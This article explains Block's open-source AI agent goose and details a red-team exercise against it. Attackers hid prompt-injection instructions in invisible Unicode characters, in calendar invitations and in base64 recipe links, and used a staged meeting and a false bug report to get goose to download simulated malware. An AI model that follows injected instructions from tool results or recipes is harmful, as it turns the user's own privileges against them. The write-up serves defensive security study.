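# Goose, Block's open-source AI agent, and the red-team attack that compromised it

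## What is goose, and how does it carry out a request?

Goose is an open-source AI agent from Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App. Block (2025) released it on 28 January 2025 as "codename goose", under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, commercially or not. Development had begun by 23 August 2024, the date that the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, gives for the first change in its code history. Block's engineers were already using goose on the day it was released.

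In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program, in this case Goose, carries them out. The model itself can only take in and produce text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file isn't deleted until Goose runs the command. At launch, Block presented Goose mainly as a programmer's tool that could read and write files, run tests and install the packages a project needs. The Agentic AI Foundation now also offers it for research, writing and data analysis.

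### The parts of the system

According to goose's architecture documentation, the software has three main components. The interface collects what the user types and displays the answers. The agent runs the main loop, passing text between the user, the model and the tools. The extensions supply the tools. Goose does not come with a language model, so the user must choose one, which can run on a company's servers or on the user's computer.

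Users can run goose as a desktop application or a command-line program. The developers wrote its core in Rust, a programming language that compiles to fast, portable programs. Agent Safehouse's *Goose*, an analysis of the source code of version 1.23.0, describes the core as a library that contains the agent logic, connects to model providers and manages sessions. It describes the command-line program, a server and the built-in tool servers as separate packages.

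A model provider is the company or program that runs the language model. Goose works with more than 15 of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Ollama (which runs models on the user's own computer), and users can switch between them in the settings.

Extensions connect to goose through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that Block helped develop. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The Google Drive extension, for instance, includes a tool for searching documents. Goose can start an MCP server as a program on the user's machine or reach one at a web address, and the *Configuration Overview* gives an example of each. The standard sets the format in which goose and the server exchange requests and results, but it does not ensure that the content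 is trustworthy. A calendar server returns whatever the calendar holds, including text from people the user has never met.

The developer extension, which comes with goose and is on by default, matters most for security. Its tools include a text editor for changing files and a shell tool that runs any command the user could type into a terminal. According to goose's *Developer Extension*, these commands run with the user's privileges. They also inherit the goose process's environment variables. These named values, which programs read as they run, often include access keys for services such as GitHub or Amazon's cloud. Users can put files off limits by listing them in a file called `.gooseignore`.

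### What "on-machine" means

InfoQ's news report *Block Launches Open-Source AI Framework Codename Goose* calls goose an "on-machine" assistant. The agent program runs on the user's machine, as do its shell commands and file edits, but the model usually does not. If the user has picked a cloud provider, goose sends each request to that provider's servers, along with the conversation so far and the results of any tool calls. When goose reads a file to answer a question, the file's contents leave the machine too.

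Block (2025) made the same qualification in a longer launch post on its open-source site, saying that code and conversations can stay on the machine unless the user chooses a cloud-based model. A fully local setup is possible, and the Agentic AI Foundation points to Ollama and Hugging Face for it. But the first-run screen, as goose's quick-start guide describes it, offers an API key (a password-like code for a model service), a ChatGPT subscription, two services that give access to many models through one account, and then "Other Providers". A new user who picks the easiest option will most likely end up with a remote model choosing commands to run on their laptop, with their files and keys within reach.

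### One request, step by step

Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes an exercise in which the company's security staff attacked colleagues through goose. It gives "What's on my calendar today?" as an example of an everyday request. Suppose the user has connected a Google Calendar extension and left the developer extension on.

After the user types the question, Goose sends it to the model with a system prompt and a list of the available tools. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and models tend to give it more weight than other text. All of this takes up part of the model's context window, which is all the text the model can consider at one time.

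The model has no direct access to the calendar, so it first produces a tool call, which is a structured request for goose to perform one action. Goose takes these requests in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. Here the call would name the calendar extension's tool for listing events and give today's date as the input. The call is only text, so goose still has to carry it out.

Goose reads the call and passes it to the calendar's MCP server. The server queries Google and returns the day's events, with their titles, times and organisers' free-text descriptions. Goose adds this reply to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The context window now holds roughly the following:

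| Text in the context window | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Goose's developers, sometimes with additions from others |
| List of tools and their descriptions | The authors of the extensions |
| "What's on my calendar today?" | The user |
| Tool call for today's events | The model |
| Event titles, times and descriptions | Whoever created the events |

Once the model has the events, it can write its answer, which goose displays, or issue another tool call, which repeats the cycle. By default, goose allows up to 1,000 turns without user input. Errors don't stop the loop, because goose returns them to the model as tool results so that it can try something else. Goose condenses long conversations, by default when they reach 80 per cent of the context window or 225,000 tokens (words or parts of words), whichever comes first.

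### Why calendar text can act as a command

An ordinary calendar program stores an event description as data and displays it. Unless the program has a bug, the description's wording can't make it do anything else, because the program's instructions are kept separately in its code. A language model has no such separation. It computes its next output from the whole context window, where the system prompt, the user's question and the event description are all text. Markers show where each piece begins and what role it has, and developers train models to prioritize the system prompt and the user over text from tools. But training only makes the model more likely to follow that priority, and neither the model nor the software around it has a mechanism that stops a sentence in a calendar entry from influencing the next tool call.

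A simple rule, such as ignoring every imperative sentence in a tool result, would not solve this, because users sometimes want goose to follow those sentences. A programmer might ask it to install a package by following the package's README file, or someone might ask for help preparing for the day's meetings when one of the invitations reads "please look at the draft budget first". Whether such a sentence is data or an instruction depends on what the user wanted, and the model has to work that out from text that an attacker may have helped to write.

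Prompt injection exploits this ambiguity. An attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Block's security staff concluded that goose, like other coding tools built on language models, cannot effectively isolate untrusted text. They expect isolation, better detectors and better models to help, but argue that for now the single context window makes prompt injection particularly powerful.

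The damage an injection can do depends on which other tools are available in the session. If only a calendar extension is enabled, a malicious event description could distort the answer, or perhaps change other events if the extension allows it. If the developer extension is also enabled, the same description could lead the model to call the shell tool, which would run the command on the user's laptop. This can happen without any component malfunctioning, since the calendar server returns the events requested and the shell tool runs the command it receives.

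### Recipes

Calendar text enters the conversation as a tool result, which a well-trained model should give little authority. A recipe can give an outsider's text more authority. Recipes are shareable files or links that package the instructions, extensions and settings for a task, so that a colleague can repeat it without redoing the setup. For example, a team might keep a code review recipe that specifies its house style and required test coverage.

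Every recipe has a title, a description, and instructions, an opening prompt or both. According to goose's *Reusable Recipes*, a recipe can also specify the model, leave blanks for the user to fill in, attach other recipes, and include shell commands that check whether the task succeeded. Recipes do not include the author's API keys, personal credentials or stored memory.

A recipe's author shares it with desktop users by copying a link. In the design that Block's team examined, the link contained the recipe as JSON encoded in base64, which turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone with a free decoder can reverse base64 in seconds, but a person glancing at the link can't read it. Clicking the link opened goose Desktop, which decoded the text and filled in the instructions and prompt of a new session.

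Goose then added those instructions to the system prompt. The template in *Create a Recipe from Your Session*, a page in Block's 2025 documentation, describes the field as "instructions to be added to the system prompt". The red team (security staff who attack their own organisation, with permission, to find weaknesses) judged that this gave a recipe's author significantly more control over the model than a calendar entry would. Users saw little of what goose was loading at the time, but the current desktop app displays the instructions before a recipe's first run.

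### Permission modes

Between the model's tool call and its execution there is a check that the user controls, the permission mode.

| Mode | Setting | What happens to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Completely autonomous | `auto` | Goose runs it without approval |
| Manual approval | `approve` | Goose waits for the user to allow or deny it |
| Smart approval | `smart_approve` | Goose runs low-risk calls and holds the others for approval |
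| Chat only | `chat` | No tools are available |

In the calendar example, goose in autonomous mode would request today's events and run any subsequent shell command without pausing for approval. Under manual approval, the user should see the shell command before it runs, but would have to notice that a question about meetings doesn't require one.

goose's approval modes ask for confirmation less often than their names suggest. The permissions documentation says that manual mode asks before any tool use, but further down it says that both approval modes ask only about tools that goose deems "write" tools, such as file edits and commands that delete, copy or move files. The user's model provider classifies the tools on a best-effort basis, so a language model helps decide which of the agent's actions the user is asked to approve. Users who want firmer control can set individual tools to "Always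 allow", "Ask before" or "Never allow" in either approval mode.

Goose is completely autonomous by default. Block's *Goose Permission Modes* gave that default in 2025, the current permissions page repeats it, and goose's configuration reference still listed the value as `auto` on 24 November 2026. A developer extension is also on from the start, so a new installation of goose can run shell commands as the user without asking, unless someone changes the settings.

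Two of Block's texts from 2025 conflict with this. *Environment Variables* listed `smart_approve` as the default, and Block promised in its longer launch post that goose "always asks for confirmation before making changes". The launch post is weak evidence, since it also describes tools as Python classes and installation through Python's package manager, which doesn't fit the Rust program in the documentation. The environment variables page is harder to dismiss. The default may have differed between parts of goose or between versions, or one page may have been out of date. Someone who checked only the environment variables page in 2025 would have expected goose to stop before risky actions.

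### From the 2025 design to the current version

Goose works much as it did in early 2025. The model requests tools, goose runs them, and the results go back into the conversation. However, the developers have replaced much of the underlying code. Releasebot's *goose Release Notes* (2026), a collected copy of the official notes, records that they deleted the old agent loop in version 1.55.0, on 16 October 2026. Its replacement is a state machine, a program that moves between defined states, such as waiting for the model or running a tool.

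The interface has also become easier to swap. Jones (2026), in *goose Doubles Down on Open in Latest Two Releases*, describes wider support for the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard that lets a terminal, a code editor or a chat bot control the same goose agent. Goose itself can use ACP to hand a request to another agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, instead of a plain model. The other agent then runs the tools, so goose no longer carries out each step of the loop.

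Since version 1.54.0, released on 8 October 2026, goose has prompted users to choose a permission mode when they first configure it, so fewer of them should end up in autonomous mode without knowing it. Version 1.60.0, released on 17 November, removed chat mode, although the configuration reference still listed it a week later. Users who want conversation without actions now have to switch off the extensions, or choose an approval mode and set the tools to "Never allow".

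## Who uses goose, and who runs the project now?

Block's own staff were the first people to use goose, and most public figures on its use still come from Block.

### Use inside Block

Coverage of the January 2025 launch said that a team of 12 had built goose in nine months, and that about 1,000 Block engineers were using it and saving roughly 20 per cent of their time. These figures are hard to trace. *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose* (Schwartz, 2025), Fortune's launch-day interview with Block's open-source lead, includes none of them. *Can a single agent automate 90% of your code fixes*, Gradient Flow's edited interview with two members of the goose team, contains the nine-month figure, but its introduction gets the software's licence wrong. On the size of the team, Block's chief technology officer, Dhanji Prasanna, later recalled giving goose's creator, Brad Axen, six or seven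 people. The figures of 1,000 engineers and 20 per cent are best treated as unsourced, and there is no known method for how the time saving was calculated.

Angie Jones (2025), then Block's head of developer relations, wrote in *MCP in the Enterprise* that thousands of Block employees were using goose every day in April 2025, and that most reported saving 50 to 75 per cent of their time on common tasks. The percentage applies only to those tasks, so someone who used to spend four hours a week on routine reports would save two to three hours.

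In *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, a 30 September 2025 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data, Prasanna said that most of the company used goose. Block tracked "manual hours saved" across the company every week and expected the figure to reach about 25 per cent by the end of the year. Prasanna called it a complicated metric that draws on several qualitative and quantitative signals. Nobody outside Block can check the percentage without those signals and their weights.

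Engineers reported saving eight to ten hours a week with goose, or 20 to 25 per cent of a 40-hour week. According to the slides for Jones (2025), in *The Accidental Revolution*, 75 per cent of engineers saved at least that much.

Employees who believe they have saved time don't necessarily produce more. In the spring 2026 talk *Building an AI Native Engineering Org*, Jones (2026) recalled a time when about 90 per cent of Block's engineers regularly generated code with tools such as goose and Claude Code. But the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, was convinced that they weren't using AI, because nothing was reaching customers any faster. Jones had usage statistics and bills showing that they were, but found that Dorsey was right about the speed. In mid-2025 most engineers were still using AI to complete lines of code or answer questions.

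Jones then picked 50 engineers to spend 30 per cent of their time preparing their teams' code for agents. They added files that explained the code and set rules for changing it, and they let colleagues hand work to an agent from Slack or an issue tracker. In one Slack conversation about a suspected bug, an engineer asked goose to investigate. Goose found the fault and suggested three fixes, then submitted the one the team chose as a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review). The exchange took five minutes.

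Three months into the programme, AI-authored code had risen by 69 per cent and automated pull requests 21-fold. Engineers also reported a 37 per cent increase in time savings. These results cover all of Block's AI coding tools, so they don't isolate goose's contribution. The extra pull requests created a backlog in code review, which Jones said Block had eased but not solved.

Block cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 jobs in 2026. At the end of the talk, Jones asked whether enabling employees to work this way had led to their layoffs, but he left the question open and did not single out goose. Dorsey's letter about the cuts does not mention goose, according to AI with Alec's *The one word missing from Jack Dorsey's letter about Block's layoffs*.

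### Use by non-engineers

Many of Block's non-technical employees couldn't install an MCP server and didn't know what an API key was. All Things Open reports that Block removed these obstacles by putting goose in its internal software centre, which installed and updated it automatically, and bundling more than 100 internal MCP servers with it. Employees connected to services through their usual company login. Block's engineers wrote all of these servers, which reduces the risk of a malicious extension but not the risk that a server returns malicious text.

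With this setup, one employee analysed 80,000 sales leads in an hour, which would previously have taken days. Others built treasury dashboards and reporting tools without knowing how to program.

Block's security staff have written about using goose to create detections, which are rules that search a company's logs for signs of an attack and raise an alert. Writing one normally requires knowledge of the log format, the monitoring platform and Python. *Democratizing Detection Engineering at Block* (Tchorz and Edwards, 2025) explains how staff can instead describe the threat to goose in plain language. Its example is a rule to catch users who add themselves to privileged groups in Okta, a service that manages logins and access rights.

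Goose first fetches the log format and sample events through an MCP server for Panther, Block's monitoring platform. It then searches existing rules for code to reuse, writes the new rule and its test cases, and runs the tests. The detection team reviews the result before anyone deploys it.

The rule in the example raises an alert when someone adds themselves to a group whose name contains a term from a list, such as "admin". Its tests would still pass if an important group's name matched nothing on the list, so a reviewer has to know which groups matter. Edwards (2025) later packaged the process into recipes in *Streamlining Detection Development with Goose Recipes*, and Block's red team also used recipes in its attack.

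Prasanna said early users worried more about goose's autonomy than their experience justified. One reason he gave was that goose has the same access rights as its user, so a salesperson's goose can't open data reserved for finance. An attacker who can steer an employee's goose can still reach whatever that employee can, but the access rights limit the damage to the rest of the company.

### Stripe's Minions

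Stripe, another payments company, built its own coding agents, called minions, on goose. Stripe engineer Alistair Gray described them in two posts, which bra1ndump's *Stripe Minions* dates to 9 and 19 February 2026. Minions work without supervision. An engineer usually starts one by tagging an app in a Slack conversation, and the minion returns a pull request.

Stripe made its own copy (a fork) of goose's code in late 2024, before Block's public launch. Neither post explains how Stripe got the code so early. The core agent loop still runs on this fork, but Stripe has changed much of what surrounds it.

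Its main addition is the "blueprint", a program that alternates between agent loops and fixed steps. For example, the model chooses how to implement a change, and then ordinary code runs linters (programs that check for common errors and style problems). The model can't skip the linters because it doesn't control that step. If the full test suite fails, the minion gets one more attempt, and after a second run the work goes back to a person.

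Stripe also limits each minion's tools. Its central MCP server, Toolshed, offers nearly 500, but a minion gets only a small selection by default. This design doesn't need features that depend on someone watching, such as interrupting the agent. Stripe's engineers use Cursor and Claude Code when they want to work alongside an agent.

Minions don't ask for approval before they act. Stripe considers this safe because each one runs on a separate cloud machine, which has no access to real user data or production services and can't freely connect to the internet. A default installation of goose on a laptop also acts without asking for approval, but it doesn't have that isolation. Even at Stripe, a malicious instruction could affect the code a minion proposes, so human review still matters.

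Stripe was merging more than 1,000 minion-written pull requests a week when it published its first post, and more than 1,300 by the second. People reviewed all of them but wrote none of the code. Stripe does not give the size of these pull requests, their share of all its pull requests, or the number that reviewers rejected, so the count shows heavy use but not how much work the minions save.

Most teams could get some of these benefits without maintaining a fork. Dolezal (2026) points out in *What you can change when your agent is open source* that a team can leave goose unchanged and require linting in the automated checks it already runs before merging code. For larger changes, the goose project publishes a guide to building customised versions.

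### How popular is goose elsewhere?

Goose had 54,756 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in late September 2026, according to OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click to add. The count measures interest rather than use, because people can star a program without installing it and don't have to star the ones they use.

Visible use on GitHub is much lower. Amplifying, a site that compares coding agents, counted 529 pieces of public work credited to goose on 12 October 2026, which placed goose 30th among the agents the site tracks. One repository accounted for 64 of the 88 code changes in its sample. This method misses private code, including Block's and Stripe's, and public work without a goose label. Actual use is certainly higher, but neither number is enough to estimate by how much.

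Contributor counts vary too, from just over 500 on OpenAlternative to 4,280 on the Agentic AI Foundation's project page, which also lists 914 contributing organisations. The two sites may count different activities. For example, one might include bug reports while the other counts only code changes. Some of the foundation's data may also be old, since its page shows only 35,342 stars.

### The move to the Agentic AI Foundation

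Block no longer owns goose, which it contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the new foundation on 9 December 2025. The other founding contributions were MCP from Anthropic and AGENTS.md from OpenAI, a standard format for files that give coding agents instructions for working on a project. The three companies are platinum members, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

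InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the new body as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, meant to give open-source agent software a neutral home and long-term support. Block's head of open source, Manik Surtani, said the donation would keep agent technology "shaped by the community and driven by merit". Block's competitors also have less reason to avoid goose if Block can't decide the project's future alone.

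The code itself moved about four months later. On 7 April 2026, Neale (2026) announced in *goose repo and site migrating to aaif* that the repository had moved from Block's GitHub account to one belonging to the foundation's goose project, and that the documentation had a new site. The software remained open source and under active development.

Block still has influence as a platinum member, but the foundation now supports some of the people who work on goose. At least one maintainer, Abhijay Jain, has received a grant from the foundation, and Jones left Block to join its staff. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that the foundation had grown from three projects at launch to ten by October 2026.

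### New software built on goose

Block still builds on goose, the project it gave away. On 18 August 2026 it released Berd, an open-source desktop app that keeps a user's conversations, files and agents together by project. Block describes Berd as "built on the goose framework" and connected through the Agent Client Protocol. Users can give each agent its own instructions, tools and animated character. Berd grew out of Block teams' work with goose, Claude Code and Codex, according to Gen.xyz's *AI agent desktop app Berd.xyz, from Jack Dorsey’s Block.xyz*. It can run agents other than goose, including Claude Code, so someone using Berd is not necessarily using goose to do the work.

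Other companies are extending goose for long, unattended jobs. On 23 October 2026, Yaron Schneider's *Introducing Dapr Durable Execution for goose* announced an integration with Dapr, an open-source system that helps programs recover from crashes. Schneider co-founded Diagrid, one of Dapr's backers, and chairs the foundation's working group on workflows. Goose could already save a conversation, but developers had to work out which steps of an interrupted job to run again. With the integration, Dapr records each completed turn, and after a crash goose resumes from the turn that was under way.

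The protection covers whole turns, not the individual actions within them. If goose sent an email or issued a refund before a crash, it could do so again when it resumes, unless the developer has added a safeguard against repeats.

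## How did Block's red team take over a laptop through goose?

Block called its red-team exercise Operation Pale Fire. According to Block, the team wanted to know how attackers could use goose to compromise staff, and especially whether it could give them an initial foothold on a company machine. The first two of the team's three campaigns failed, and the third ended with simulated malware running on an employee's laptop.

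Two members of the team, Josiah Peedikayil and Wes Ring, wrote Block's account of the exercise. Block's *Posts tagged* (2026) dates it to 15 January 2026. They also presented the exercise at a security conference in San Francisco on 4 March, according to the agenda in AI Era's *[un]prompted Conference* (2026). Peedikayil spoke about it later that month at BSidesSF, another security conference in the city.

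Some further details come from ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, an unsigned summary of a talk by the team. It should be read with some care because its opening says the first campaign ran code on employees' laptops, but its body explains why that campaign failed.

### When did the exercise take place?

The campaigns most likely ran in spring 2025, a few months after goose's public release, although the accounts disagree. ZenML dates them to autumn 2024 and adds that the team wanted to find weaknesses before Block published the code. An online listing for Block's BSidesSF talk also mentions plans to open-source goose. In its own write-up, however, Block says it recognised the need for such a test when it released goose, which was in January 2025.

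Most of the details fit the later date. By ZenML's own account, the first campaign failed partly because some employees were using Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In the last campaign, the team posed as outsiders reporting a bug in goose's recipes, a pretext that would have made little sense before the software was public.

Goose's developers were also still introducing users to recipes that spring. NewReleases' *github block/goose v1.0.20* lists a rewritten recipes guide among its changes. NewReleases' *github block/goose v1.0.24*, for the 15 May 2025 release, lists a blog post on building and sharing recipes as a team.

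Another clue to when planning began is a blog post about hidden text. Block says the post had just appeared when the team was preparing its first campaign, but names only the blog, Embrace The Red. The post may have been *Sneaky Bits*, which announces an update to a tool for hiding text and mentions ChatGPT 4.5, a model from February 2025. But the blog had covered hidden text before, so Block may have meant an older post, and planning could still have begun in autumn 2024, while goose was an internal tool.

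### Campaign one: calendar invitations

The team first surveyed the MCP extensions that Block's employees commonly used, looking for any that brought outsiders' text into goose's context window. The Google Calendar extension did this. People outside Block could send invitations that appeared directly on an employee's main work calendar, and Google's API let the sender turn off the notification email. Companies routinely scan email for phishing, so an invitation without an email avoided that check. The team also gave its calendar a name that would blend in with Block's own.

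The red team put instructions in the event description, where the model would read them when an employee asked goose about the day's calendar. The instructions encouraged the model to use goose's shell tool to run a command that supposedly checked for an update to the calendar extension. The command would actually contact the red team's server, then download and run a simulated infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords, keys and other data. The team modelled the infostealer on malware that Block's threat intelligence staff were seeing in real attacks, so the exercise would also test the company's defenders.

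Models had become better at sticking to the user's task, so the team needed a long passage, rather than a brief instruction, to draw them away from it. Anyone who opened the invitation would have noticed such a passage, so the team hid it in invisible Unicode characters.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that don't show on screen. Many of these have legitimate uses, such as controlling the direction of Arabic text or the appearance of an emoji. But an attacker can also use them to hide a message in a description that looks harmless to the reader. The software passes the hidden characters to the model with the rest of the text.

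Embrace The Red reports that many language models interpret one group of invisible characters directly as instructions. With other groups, the attacker may have to tell the model how to decode the text or get it to use a tool. Goose had no protection against invisible characters at the time, and Block's team found that it readily processed the ones in the invitation.

The team sent its invitations at 8 a.m. for a meeting at 9 a.m. the same day, with a message urging recipients to ask goose about their calendar. After about 50 invitations, the team hit a Google limit. It hadn't found the limit in testing because it doesn't apply to invitations within an organisation. The team continued at 50 a day and watched for requests to the server that held the infostealer. After about five days, none had arrived.

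### Why did the invitations fail?

The red team sent roughly 250 invitations, at 50 a day for five days. The attack worked only if an employee asked goose about the calendar, the extension returned the malicious event, and the model followed the hidden instructions. The server recorded only attacks that got through all three steps. Block does not report how many recipients asked goose about the calendar, so the result doesn't show how often models read the instructions without following them.

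In some cases the instructions probably never reached the model. After a major update during the campaign, the calendar extension often fetched the wrong range of dates and missed the malicious event. According to ZenML, the update also made the extension add much more text to the context window, which made the model less likely to make another tool call after reading the calendar. Later models have larger context windows, so this second effect may be weaker now.

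The attack's success also depended on the model. Block let employees choose from many models from different companies, but the red team had tuned its instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Employees who used Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4 were largely unaffected, according to ZenML. Even Sonnet 3.5 didn't follow the instructions every time, because a model's output is partly random. The same text can lead to a shell command in one session and an ordinary summary of the day's meetings in the next.

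The team had also tested the attack under easier conditions than it met in practice. Its test calendars contained two or three invitations, but employees' calendars typically had eight to ten, so the malicious description made up a much smaller share of what the model read. Employees also had different extensions switched on, which added text that the tests hadn't included.

Some techniques worked in testing and failed the next day because the model had changed. The team concluded that it should have built an automated system to try the injection on every model and version. When someone asked how to account for randomness when measuring an attack, the presenter suggested repeating the test many times but had no more definite answer.

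Calendar text is still unsafe. Developers can repair an extension that fetches the wrong dates, and the model would then receive the malicious event again. An attacker with more time could also tune the instructions for several models and test them on fuller calendars.

### Campaign two: a recipe and a staged meeting

The team blamed the failure partly on where its instructions had ended up, so it turned to recipes to get them into the system prompt. It expected this to work more consistently across different models, extensions and versions of goose.

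A recipe also avoided two problems from the first campaign, because its instructions did not have to pass through the calendar extension and were in place before the conversation filled up with other text. The team first tried a recipe that opened Chrome and played a "Rick Roll", the music video that pranksters trick people into watching.

For the real attack, the team again hid the instructions in invisible characters. A recipe link's encoding already made it unreadable at a glance, and now even an employee who decoded it would see nothing suspicious. According to ZenML, the hidden characters still produced long, repetitive stretches in the encoded link, but only someone who knew roughly how long the link should be was likely to notice.

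The team still had to persuade employees to open the recipe. It sent invitations labelled "Rescheduled" that promoted a "really cool tool" and linked to the recipe. The link passed through a website that the team controlled, but the redirect was too fast to attract attention. The team also added a Google Meet link to make the invitation look legitimate. Employees joined the call, which caught the red team unprepared the first time. For a later meeting, the team made a slide deck about recipes.

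In that meeting, the red team shared its screen and ran what looked like an internal training session. It finished with a demonstration, walking the attendees through running the poisoned recipe themselves. Google Meet gave the attendees little warning that the host was an outsider. It notified hosts when someone from another organisation joined, but guests at another organisation's meeting saw only a yellow box and had to hover over it to find out who was external.

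The team's server received several requests, but the infostealer never ran. Block attributes this to a typo in the injected instructions, which stopped goose from downloading the malware. According to ZenML, goose had corrected the typo on its own during testing, so the team hadn't noticed it. An ordinary script with the same mistake would probably have failed in every test, and the team would have fixed it before the meeting.

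Block counts the meeting as a successful phish because employees opened and ran the recipe. It's less clear how well the injection worked, because Block doesn't specify what the requests were for. They may show that goose tried to follow the hidden instructions, or only that people clicked the link, since it went through a site the team controlled.

### Campaign three: a false bug report

The team fixed the typo and kept sending invitations, but at 50 a day it could reach few people. It decided instead to directly approach goose's developers, whom it could contact through public channels.

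The cover story was a bug in how recipes handled Arabic. Arabic is written from right to left, and software designed for left-to-right languages often displays it incorrectly, so the report was plausible. One member of the red team had experience with right-to-left text and made the bug look genuine.

Developers usually have to reproduce a bug before they can fix it, which for a bug in a recipe means running the recipe. An employee investigating the report ran the recipe, and Goose followed the hidden instructions and ran the simulated infostealer on the employee's laptop.

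Arabic may also have made the recipe's invisible characters less suspicious. Embrace The Red points out that right-to-left text can legitimately contain invisible characters that control its direction. A developer who found them in the recipe could have mistaken them for part of the bug. Neither Block nor ZenML suggests that the team planned this, so it may just have been a convenient result of the team's language skills.

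### How did Block detect the attack?

Block's monitoring systems flagged unusual behaviour shortly after the third campaign began. The company's Detection and Response Team isolated the affected environment and contacted the red team, which confirmed it was responsible. Together the two teams traced the attack from goose's processing of the instructions to the resulting activity on the laptop.

The infostealer's behaviour triggered the alerts, according to ZenML. Neither account mentions an alert about the recipe or its hidden text. Block's existing controls worked against this malware, which the team had modelled on a common real-world threat. The controls might have been less effective against an attack that looked more like a developer's normal work, such as a command that copied a few source files. Block concluded that it needed to see more of how agents interact with the machines they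 run on.

In a later exercise, the attackers and defenders looked together for other signs. They found that the invisible characters appeared in logs as unusual symbols. Defenders could search for these symbols, but only if they had written a rule to do so.

Block does not report how long the laptop was infected before it was isolated, or what the infostealer had collected by then. In a real attack, even a short delay could be harmful, because isolating a laptop prevents further theft but stolen passwords and access keys generally keep working until someone changes or revokes them.

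The accounts also differ on how many machines the team compromised. Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026* (2026), a catalogue of conference talks, refers to employee "laptops", as does the opening of ZenML's summary. Block reports one laptop, and its figure is the most reliable because its own team ran the exercise.

### Did the injection or the deception matter more?

In the successful attack, the team invented a problem, asked for help and got an employee to open a malicious recipe. Attackers have long used the same trick with documents and scripts, and a developer willing to run a stranger's recipe might also have run a stranger's script.

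The injection made the request look much safer. Most developers know that running an unknown program is risky, and they can read a script before they run it. But this recipe appeared to contain only harmless text, and it opened in a tool the developer's own team had built. Once the employee was tricked into running the recipe, the injection made goose download and start the malware, so the employee didn't have to do either.

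Over the three campaigns, the team got further as it put more effort into deceiving people. The invitations sent without email produced no requests, the live meeting got employees to run a recipe, and the direct conversation led to a compromise. But the team also changed its technical approach after the first campaign, moving its instructions from a calendar entry to the system prompt. It did not test the false bug report with an ordinary malicious script, or the recipe without a cover story, so it is unclear how much the deception and the technical approach each contributed.

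The red team infected one laptop, which proves that the attack can work, but Block gives no success rate for any of the campaigns. Its write-up leaves out how many people received invitations in total, how many ran the recipe and which model the compromised employee was using.

Block also doesn't say which permission mode the employee was using, or whether goose asked for approval before it ran the command. In autonomous mode, the default, goose would have run it without asking, and a stricter setting might have prevented the infection. If goose did ask, the employee approved a download while investigating a problem with Arabic text, so the approval step failed to stop the attack.

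## What was fixed, and would the fixes stop a similar attack?

By January 2026, when Block published its account of the exercise, the company had tightened its calendar settings and goose's developers had changed how the desktop app loads recipes. The project has also added several general defences against prompt injection, most of which users have to switch on.

### Calendar invitations

At Block, an outsider's invitation now appears on an employee's main calendar only if it comes from a known sender or the employee has acknowledged it in some way. This stops the silent delivery that the first campaign relied on. Block changed a setting in Google Calendar, not in goose, so other organisations have to make the same change themselves for the same protection.

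An attacker who has taken over a known contact's account could still get an invitation through. The calendar policy also doesn't cover emails, shared documents and web pages, where Goose can read text written by outsiders. The policy wouldn't have affected the attack that succeeded, because it reached a developer through the project's public channels.

### Recipes and invisible characters

The first time someone runs a recipe in goose Desktop, the app now shows a "New Recipe Warning" with the recipe's title, description and instructions. The user has to click "Trust and Execute" to continue. According to goose's troubleshooting guide, the warning appears again only if the recipe changes. The guide describes the warning only for the desktop app, not for the command line.

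This warning alone would have done little against Block's red team, whose instructions were invisible. How goose handles invisible characters therefore matters more, and accounts of this differ. Block reports that the app strips zero-width characters (one kind of invisible character) when it loads a recipe. The project's documentation page *Prompt Injection Detection* mentions only a warning, which appears when a user imports a recipe containing characters from the Unicode Tag Block. The contributor amed-xyz (2025) added an alert of this kind to the desktop app in a code change merged on 19 August 2025.

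Both accounts could be right if goose warns the user and also removes the characters before the model receives the text. But if goose only warns, a user who continues past the warning still passes the hidden instructions to the model. The documentation doesn't promise that goose removes the characters, so users can't rely on it.

The Tag Block contains invisible counterparts of ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation, so it is convenient for writing hidden messages. But an attacker can also encode messages in invisible characters outside the block, such as the zero-width space. Goose can't reject every invisible character, because many have legitimate uses.

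The alert also doesn't tell users when a scan fails. When another developer asked about this case during the code review, amed-xyz replied that the app falls back to the generic warning, so a recipe that goose failed to scan looks the same to the user as one that passed.

If goose does strip the hidden text, an attacker has to make the instructions visible, and the dialog gives the developer a chance to read them. The cover story from the third campaign would make that harder. A model can follow instructions in Arabic, but a developer who doesn't know the language can't tell whether they are malicious.

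Block concluded that no single control would have prevented the attack. That seems too pessimistic about this version of it, because the model would have received no malicious instructions if goose had stripped the hidden characters. But the conclusion is fair for the wider class of attack, since the red team could have tried again with visible text.

Recipes that people submit to the project on GitHub go through a further check. According to a blog post by goose (2025), each submission starts a copy of goose in an isolated container, and that copy scans the recipe for dangerous content. A recipe that a stranger sends directly to a developer as a link doesn't go through this scan.

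### How injection detection works

Injection detection examines the model's requests to goose, regardless of how the malicious text arrived. The contributor dorien-koelemeijer (August 2025) proposed a version based on pattern matching in *Prompt injection detection*, and Block reported in its write-up that goose had adopted an initial version.

When the model requests a tool call, goose compares the text of the request, such as a shell command, with a list of known dangerous patterns. The list includes deleting system files, downloading and running remote scripts, and reading SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Each match receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the user's threshold, goose pauses and displays an alert with the score, an explanation and a reference number. The user can choose "Allow Once" or "Deny", and goose logs the decision.

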